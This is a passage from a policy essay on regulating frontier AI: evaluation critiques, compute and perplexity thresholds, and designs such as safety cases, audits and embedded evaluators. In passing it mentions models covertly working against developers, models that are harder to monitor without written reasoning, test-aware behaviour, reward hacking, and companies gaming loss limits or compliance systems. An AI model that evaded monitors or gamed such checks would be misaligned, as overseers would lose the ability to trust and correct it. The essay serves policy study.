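Some critics think the growth of evaluation work was a mistake. They argue that a test reduces danger only if somebody has to act on a bad result, so people who fear a catastrophe should have campaigned for laws that require action instead of running tests without such laws. In their view, evaluation has displaced efforts to regulate AI.

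The critics also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Under voluntary testing, an AI company can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and a tester who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. AISI states that its tests do not certify any model as safe. Reassuring results could do harm if politicians take them to mean that nothing needs to be done yet.

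The critics also say evaluators are not independent, since companies decide who gets access and many evaluators used to work for those companies. METR's chief executive has said its early work was not meaningful oversight, because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to raise the alarm.

Defenders of evaluation reply that the EU and several American states now have relevant laws, and that evaluators helped make them possible. Legislators can more easily require a test that already exists than one nobody has invented. Since a product is normally legal until legislators restrict it, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, and test results are useful evidence for them. Shared careers are also hard to avoid in such a small field. These replies answer well the claim that evaluation needs laws that do not exist, but they are weaker on what happens after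 a bad result, because the American state laws do not oblige a company to stop.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. The US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6, so governments will sometimes restrain a frontier model. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government acted, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle among the president's advisers. Better tests would not have had more influence, though they might have if a law had specified which results should lead to which action.

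Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that policymakers should use imperfect tests, because they will otherwise rely on impressions and because they can learn something even from a poor test if they understand what it measured. Manheim, who also co-wrote the paper on the four forms of Goodhart's law, concedes that scores are hard to compare between models, that developers aim for good results on well-known tests, and that nobody can say in general whether 90% is a good score. Manheim has an interest in the outcome, having helped lead an effort to agree on good evaluation practice.

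Manheim reaches a different conclusion from the critics but agrees with them that information is worthless if it changes nobody's decision. Manheim also accepts that evaluations therefore need a framework, in company policy or in law, that specifies what to do with the results. If so, a rule that requires a response to bad results would make existing evaluation work more valuable even if the rule funded no new research.

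Manheim's defence also barely addresses how many people should do this work. The first measurement of a danger is usually the most informative, so showing that some evaluation is better than none does not justify moving a fiftieth researcher onto it. Some researchers worry that evaluation attracts people partly because it is unusually easy to start, although doing it well is as hard as any other science. If a few excellent evaluations provide most of the value, a rule that produces many mediocre ones could make the field look much larger while adding little knowledge of the models.

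## How early AI tests and thresholds become fixed in rules

Better tests help a regulator only if the rules can be updated to use them. Password expiry and the rabbit eye test both stayed in force for years after researchers showed their faults, because rules referred to them. AI rules are too new to have such a record, but their texts already show which parts could go out of date and who can change them.

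### From research method to legal presumption

A test usually reaches the law in stages, and testing for dangerous capabilities is the clearest AI example. Researchers first devised experiments to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or run a cyberattack. From 2023, companies wrote such experiments into voluntary policies like Anthropic's RSP. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed similar safety commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and covers the matching guidance in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

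Evaluation methods were adopted in commitments before they were mature. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that commitments like those made in Seoul gave them.

The last stage is legal. In the EU, companies can rely on the Code only until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. Companies may still use another method if they can show that it is adequate, but by this point auditors have templates for the accepted method and lawyers recommend it, so few companies will want to be the first to use something else.

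| Provision | What it fixes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's framework under SB 53 | The company's own tests and thresholds | The company, which must publish and justify material changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Four risks to consider and kinds of evidence to gather | A redrafting process that the AI Office organises |
| EU threshold | 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
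| California threshold | 10^26 operations | The state legislature |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | National standards bodies, by international vote |

### What California's threshold covers

Laws most often define a frontier model by computing power, according to the think tank Third Way. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), according to the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces.

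In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models stay below the law's threshold even under its broad way of counting.

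Anthropic could still be covered by the law. A single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic may have had one, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of its released models and none of its unreleased ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute than that. Anthropic's compliance plan for SB 53 also suggests that the company considers itself covered.

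SB 53 requires transparency reports for new or substantially modified frontier models, as the National Law Review explains. A Claude model below the law's training-compute threshold doesn't count as a frontier model, so the law requires no such report for it, however capable it is. Anthropic can still choose to publish one.

A company that has never exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run exceeding that threshold, even if it did nothing to slow its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3×10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 in 2027 and about 3.3×10^25 in 2028, and a newcomer could then match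 it without coming under the law.

A model trained with 5×10^25 operations falls outside California's definition but inside the EU's. Kaplan did not give figures for each model, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the models fall between the two thresholds.

When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that faster computers and continued investment could bring more models under the law. The law could cover more models and still miss dangerous ones, because the largest training runs keep growing while the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model shrinks. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, California's 2025 expert report had warned that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad. They can miss a small model that helps design malware and catch a large one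 that only does business analytics.

### Who can move the line

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It can still consider the disclosure because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

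The statute also sets criteria for the department's definition. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, companies should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the decision should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Computing power does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, since Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated how much it used. Nesov has revised his own estimate for one series of Claude models downwards.

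Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan disclosed four days later. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small companies most of the cost. But lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily, since a tenfold cut lasts about two years if methods improve threefold a year.

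A Michigan bill sets its threshold by spending instead of computing power, covering anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors one definition for every state, so that developers do not need a dozen compliance plans. Shared definitions are cheaper to follow but harder to revise. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so both legislatures would have to act to correct it in both states.

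### The dispute over perplexity

If computing power no longer tracks ability well, a rule could measure ability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. If the model improves to 1 in 3, its perplexity falls to 3. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

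Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and does not run out of hard questions as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to any particular danger, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

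Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly on the grounds that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
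| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Under a limit, a company gains if its model looks worse at prediction than it is. The company could change how training ends, or train the model for a goal other than predicting the next piece of text, with little harm to the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it, but to lower a score on the capability index it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme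 example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be very capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training goal is gaming or ordinary research.

The last objection is that a limit would lead companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models given the same later training, misaligned behaviour was rarest in the largest (a score of 2.67, against 3.19 for the smallest). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing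 out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring also improve.

It is uncertain how much a cap would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for leading companies, but if it holds, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap as a first standard that companies could amend. They admit it might crowd out better limits but think the benefit of having any real standard outweighs that risk.

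If a legislature had set a perplexity threshold in early 2024, perplexity would have become a weaker guide to ability within about a year, when o1 and o3 appeared. Perplexity is probably a better measure than computing power because it reflects more efficient methods as well as bigger machines, but it would still have needed replacing sooner than most laws change.

### "State of the art" and formal standards

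The EU's Code of Practice largely avoids this problem by not naming particular tests. It calls for "state of the art" evaluations, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. In principle, a test that was good enough in 2025 stops being good enough once a clearly better one exists, without any amendment to the text. The Code also includes a principle of innovation in safety and security, which says that methods are still developing and that a company may reach equal or better safety by other means. The principle guides how people read the Code but does not oblige anyone to do research.

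Harmonised standards move much more slowly. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk uses of AI, with an initial deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation at the end of October 2025. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. A finished standard creates the legal presumption only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a revision must go through much of the same process. The standards requested in 2023 would not replace the Code because they do not cover the Article 55 duties on general-purpose models.

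ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes out of date more slowly because it sets no requirements for how models behave. To get a certificate, a company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and keep improving its system for managing AI, but it does not have to reach a score on any test. Two certified companies could therefore release models that differ greatly in how often they help with dangerous requests. The certificate fits Power's account of auditors who check an organisation's controls because they cannot judge its work.

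### The case for fixed tests

Flexible wording has a serious drawback, because it lets companies define their own tests. Suppose one company reports that its model answered 40% of the questions in its own test on biological weapons, and another reports 55% on a different test. Both tests may be state of the art, but a regulator cannot tell from these scores which model is more dangerous. A company that fears a bad result can also choose the test on which its model looks safest and defend the choice as a scientific judgement.

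Fixed measures also reveal change over time. OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen data from its own code. Because the data stayed the same, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) could show that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Changing the test with every model would have hidden this acceleration, which is a good reason to keep running an old test even after it stops being a sensible condition for release.

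California may be moving towards fixed requirements. Under recommendations released in November 2026, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies could no longer set their own standards, but the state would have to choose among immature tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, points out that loss of control and even biological and cyber capability lack agreed evaluation methods. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed.

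### Ways to slow ossification

Legislators can delegate updates to thresholds. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, and Parliament or the Council normally has three months to object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. California allows neither kind of adjustment to its own threshold. Restoring the Attorney General's power would allow one, although an agency that can tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too, and companies would lobby the agency instead of the legislature.

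If a required test has an expiry date, whoever wants to keep it must justify doing so. For example, an evaluation might lapse after two years unless the regulator publishes evidence that its results still help predict how models behave. The risk is that a test lapses and leaves no rule in force. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar risk in the federal framework, which could displace state laws before its own system works. A regulator could avoid a gap by running the old and new tests side by side for the last few months before the old one expires, which would also show how their scores relate.

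Rules can also accept alternatives, as the American air pollution rules do when a new instrument matches the reference method. AI has few reference methods worth matching, but a regulator could use models with planted faults to compare both auditors and tests. If the accepted test finds the planted fault in 12 of 20 models and a company's new test finds it in 16, the company has a case for using the new one. With only 20 models, the difference could be luck, so the regulator would want more. It would also need new kinds of fault each time, or companies would learn to build tests that find only the faults researchers already know how to plant.

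## Rule designs meant to reward progress on unsolved problems

Even an up-to-date test gives a company no reason to work on a problem that nobody has a test for. In the multitask model, a rule that encouraged such work would have to raise v, the return a lab earns on research, but a regulator cannot measure research the way it measures a refusal rate. Some proposals would delay a release until the missing knowledge exists, or pay whoever supplies it. Others would set how much a company must spend, replace fixed metrics with expert judges, or free researchers' time.

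### Safety cases for AI

Under a safety-case rule, a company could not release a model until a regulator had accepted its argument that the model was safe enough. Britain already applies this kind of rule to oil platforms. Research that supplied a missing step in the argument would be worth the earnings the company would otherwise lose to delay. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a method that let the company finish its case 30 days sooner would be worth $300 million.

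In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A company can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that people can trust the model despite its abilities, or that AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for it. Existing capability tests mostly support the argument from weakness, which fails as models become more capable. Researchers have outlined an argument from controls, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that nobody has demonstrated a complete one for a powerful and possibly misaligned model.

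A regulator that kept to its standard might therefore impose a pause of unknown length. If it was pressured to allow releases, it might instead accept a weak argument, as happened with the Nimrod.

Companies would also choose the easiest argument to make, which is often that the model cannot do much harm. Testers who don't try hard find fewer dangerous abilities. Karnofsky felt pressure to reach this conclusion under a voluntary policy that only implied a pause, and a legal bar on release would increase that pressure. A regulator could counter this by giving a hostile team the model and several weeks to refute the company's argument.

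OpenAI already writes safety cases for models in training and internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months at OpenAI testing claims that such a case would need, such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards. No law makes a model's release depend on the results.

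Whether a safety-case rule increases research depends on whether researchers can realistically solve the remaining problem. Europe's deadlines did not succeed in replacing animal tests of cancer risk. If proving that a model has no hidden aims is as hard, researchers might spend years on arguments that a regulator would accept and neglect slower, sounder approaches.

### A third of the research budget

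Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2024 that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Such a rule would protect the safety budget even when the work produced nothing to show an inspector, so it would suit research that often fails.

The obvious way to game a safety spending requirement is to relabel existing work. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $500 million on safety, and must now spend $3 billion on safety. Training models to follow instructions makes them both safer and easier to sell, so the lab reclassifies $1.5 billion of that work as safety research. Only $1 billion of the $2.5 billion increase is then new safety work.

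In China, companies paid a lower tax rate if their reported research spending exceeded a set share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 24% of this reported spending was relabelled expenses. Chinese tax officials could compare the figures with other items in a company's accounts. Relabelling would probably be harder to detect in AI safety, because researchers don't agree on what counts as safety research.

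Computing power is easier to count than safety spending, but outsiders still need access to the records. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to that share. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team.

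A levy makes relabelling harder because the company no longer decides how to spend the money. Since the mid-2000s Italy has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend promoting medicines to doctors. In the first three funding rounds, its medicines agency used part of the money to fund about 150 studies in areas of little commercial interest. A company could still reduce its payment by classifying promotional spending as something else.

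A levy of 1% on AI revenue of $50 billion would raise $500 million a year, several times the planned budget of Britain's AISI. The money would achieve less if the researchers it funded could not study the most capable models, or if universities used it to hire people already doing the same work inside companies.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for results, so relabelling doesn't help. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI model report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Nobody solved the problem, and the judges rewarded promising ideas instead. Sums like these can attract students and independent researchers but will not change what a large company does. A much larger prize would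 give entrants more reason to submit something that only looked like a solution.

In a purchase commitment, funders promise to buy a product if someone develops it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers agreed to a long-run price of no more than $3.50 a dose and received about another $3.50 on each early dose. They supplied vaccines for well over 100 million children. However, the first of these vaccines were already close to completion in 2009, so the scheme is better evidence that purchase commitments expand production than that they lead to inventions.

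A government could promise to buy the first tool that finds a stated share of the hidden faults in AI models. It would have to write the specification before anyone knew what a solution looked like, and developers would then build to it.

### Six extra months for drug makers

American drug companies used to test few medicines on children, who are a small market and hard to recruit for trials. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to send a company a written request for specific paediatric studies. A company that completes them gets six more months of protection from generic competition on every product containing that ingredient, including those for adults. It earns the extension even if the medicine proves useless or harmful in children.

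In 2001 the FDA told Congress that the incentive had produced more paediatric studies and prescribing information than any earlier law or regulation. Michael Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The 141 trials of these drugs led the FDA to extend the approved uses of 29 drugs to more children and to approve new uses for 3. The median cost of the trials was $36.4 million per drug. For the 18 drugs with enough sales data, the median net return to the company was $176 million.

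Patients and insurers paid for that return because cheaper generics arrived later. The FDA's 2001 report estimated the cost at roughly $700 million a year, or about half a per cent of national drug spending.

The reward depends on adult sales and has little to do with what doctors learn about children. In an earlier study of nine drugs, Jennifer Li and colleagues found that companies' results ranged from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $508 million. The GAO reported in 2007 that companies had agreed to 173 of the FDA's 214 requests for pediatric studies of drugs still under patent, but to only 1 of 16 for drugs whose patents had expired. Of 253 studies that companies submitted from 1998 to 2004, only 45% appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

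Two features of the scheme would suit AI safety: the regulator chooses the question, and a company earns the reward for a sound study whatever the result. A company that showed that a popular method of detecting deception fails would earn as much as one that showed it works. Patents matter much less to AI developers, so legislators would need another reward, such as a tax credit or preference in government contracts. Permission to release a model sooner would be a poor choice, because earlier release could undo some of the safety the study was meant to provide.

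Companies would bargain over the wording of each request and do the minimum it allowed. A large reward could also draw researchers away from a problem they considered more important, so the scheme would depend on the regulator choosing good questions.

### Licensed private regulators

Few governments employ enough people who can choose such questions or judge the answers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to do much of this work. The government would set the required outcomes, every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, and each regulator would choose its own methods. A regulator that developed a quicker or more convincing test for hidden goals could win customers, so regulators would have a commercial reason to fund research on testing.

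Regulators might also win customers by being lenient. The government would have to revoke the licences of regulators that let dangerous models through, which is difficult if the danger is a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet.

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was to be voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. A certificate from a lenient body would therefore have been almost as useful as one from a strict body. The bill stalled in the Senate that year.

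An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make private auditors stricter. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported figures just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the arrangement for a random half of the 473 factories they studied. These factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking a reading took only a second measurement, but a regulator checking AI auditors would need something like models with planted faults to see whether the auditors find them.

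### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

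The missing methods are research problems, and a law could reward solving them, for instance by requiring fewer inspections of the first developer to pass a third-level audit. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research and trials of the higher levels, but they do not propose a legal reward.

They also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to set their own criteria instead of checking the tests a company has chosen. Findings would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one does for American accounting firms, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to seek out a favourable auditor. The Illinois law, by contrast, lets the developer pick its own auditor.

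### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A more direct approach is to place evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who follow training and talk to staff could also tell whether a team understands a problem or has only written about it well. A company that expected this scrutiny would have more reason to do research that no metric measures.

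Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in November. The table shows the terms for four of the evaluators' projects, taken from METR, Transluce and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

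| Company and evaluator | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did so |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
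| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but a board committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

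The rule about conversations with staff could matter a great deal, because an audit of documents may miss an engineer's remark that a required test is worthless. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how redaction can make an assessment harder to check. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR described the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

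METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Expert readers can evidently get a company to improve its argument, but it is too early to tell whether they can get it to do new research.

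Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR refuses payment from the companies, which removes one source of pressure, but a law guaranteeing access would do more to address the complaint about authority.

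Amodei cited banking as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to the idea in September, because some bank supervisors work alongside bank employees. That precedent is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Its employees told him that supervisors stationed at banks deferred to the banks, and one said this deference took about three weeks to set in. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though it would also make AI companies more worried about their secrets.

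Embedded evaluation also takes up the time of company staff, who have to explain their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spending on that scale could train many new evaluators or raise the pay of existing ones.

### Audits of what staff understand

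AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so people may approve research they don't understand. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, completing most of each task while a person supervised. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to the training method and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work on it would stop until they can. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything.

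Companies would probably slow some automated work and make staff read more of it. Teams might also rehearse answers or have an AI model coach them, although anyone who can then answer unexpected questions has learned something useful.

The proposal would not require contributors to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can do so reliably. The audits would therefore preserve existing understanding but give companies little direct reason to extend it to models' hidden aims. Bodkin and colleagues support the idea by citing signs that human review is declining in open-source AI projects, but no AI company has yet tried the audits.

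### Automating compliance

Compliance work need not take up researchers' time if AI can do it. O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks AI could take over, including running evaluations, preparing transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and writing to regulators. Automating these tasks would bring their k closer to zero in the multitask model. It would not shorten a mandatory waiting period, and some tests need human testers.

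O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a law could take effect only once compliance becomes cheap. Their example is a law on models that help amateurs engineer pathogens. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify covered models for at most $10,000 per model, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless models and missing at most 1% of dangerous ones. The prospect of such a law would create a market for the test.

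The accuracy requirement is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on about 300 of them and see no misses, and nobody has 300 such models. Even a test that met the standard would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, it would flag about 10 harmless models along with about 10 dangerous ones.

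A law with this trigger might never take effect if the problem is unsolved. Developers that disliked the law would have a reason not to build the test, and O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could arrive before the tool. The design therefore suits known tests whose only obstacle is cost.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose lighter enforcement for companies that use an approved compliance system. This invites adversarial Goodhart, because a company could feed the system misleading information or learn what makes it report compliance. They would deny lighter enforcement to companies that did this, and they want the systems to resist manipulation. But a regulator would still have to detect the manipulation, and a company's AI could test thousands of versions of a report on a copy of the system to find one that passes.

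Cheap compliance may also lead regulators to ask for more of it, and managers can move the researchers it frees to product work.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. The principles listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

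The wait would give safety researchers and outside testers time with a finished model, which the six-person team in the opening example did not have. But the company would get no reward for what it learned, and could assign the researchers to other work. A legislature could add a reward by making the length of the wait depend on the evidence the company produced.

Companies could avoid a waiting period by improving a model in steps too small to count as a new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delay is small because companies could continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

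Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about how long the research will take, a wait of two or three months mainly gives testers time to use existing methods.

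A fixed period can also rush the testers. In 1992, Congress gave the FDA target dates for reviewing drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed the data.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it rewards | Who judges | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before release | A convincing argument that a model is safe enough | Regulator | Required for British oil platforms; OpenAI writes voluntary ones for AI |
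| Required share of research spending | Money or computing power labelled as safety | Accountants | Not by law; OpenAI reportedly missed its own target |
| Levy for outside research | Good research proposals | Grant committees | Italy, for medicines |
| Prize or purchase commitment | A result specified in advance | Expert panel or buyer | Small prizes in AI; a large commitment for vaccines |
| Reward for a requested study | A sound study, whatever it finds | The regulator that asked for it | American medicines for children |
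| Licensed private regulators | Meeting outcomes that the government sets | Competing private bodies | No; a California bill stalled |
| Audits with levels of assurance | Claims that survive closer inspection | Independent auditors | At the lowest level |
| Embedded evaluators | Work that convinces experts inside the company | Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Comprehension audits | Staff who understand their AI-assisted work | Independent auditors | No |
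| Law that starts when compliance is cheap | Cheap and accurate compliance tools | Government | No |
| Wait before internal use | Nothing directly | Nobody, unless the wait depends on evidence | Anthropic has committed to 14 days |

None of these designs has an equivalent of the smokestack monitor, so those that reward research rely on expert judgement. Legislators could improve several of the designs by having the same embedded evaluators decide which projects count towards a spending rule, choose the questions for requested studies and try to refute safety cases. However, a few dozen people, many of whom know one another, would then influence both what companies study and whether the results count, and a mistake they shared could misdirect the whole field.
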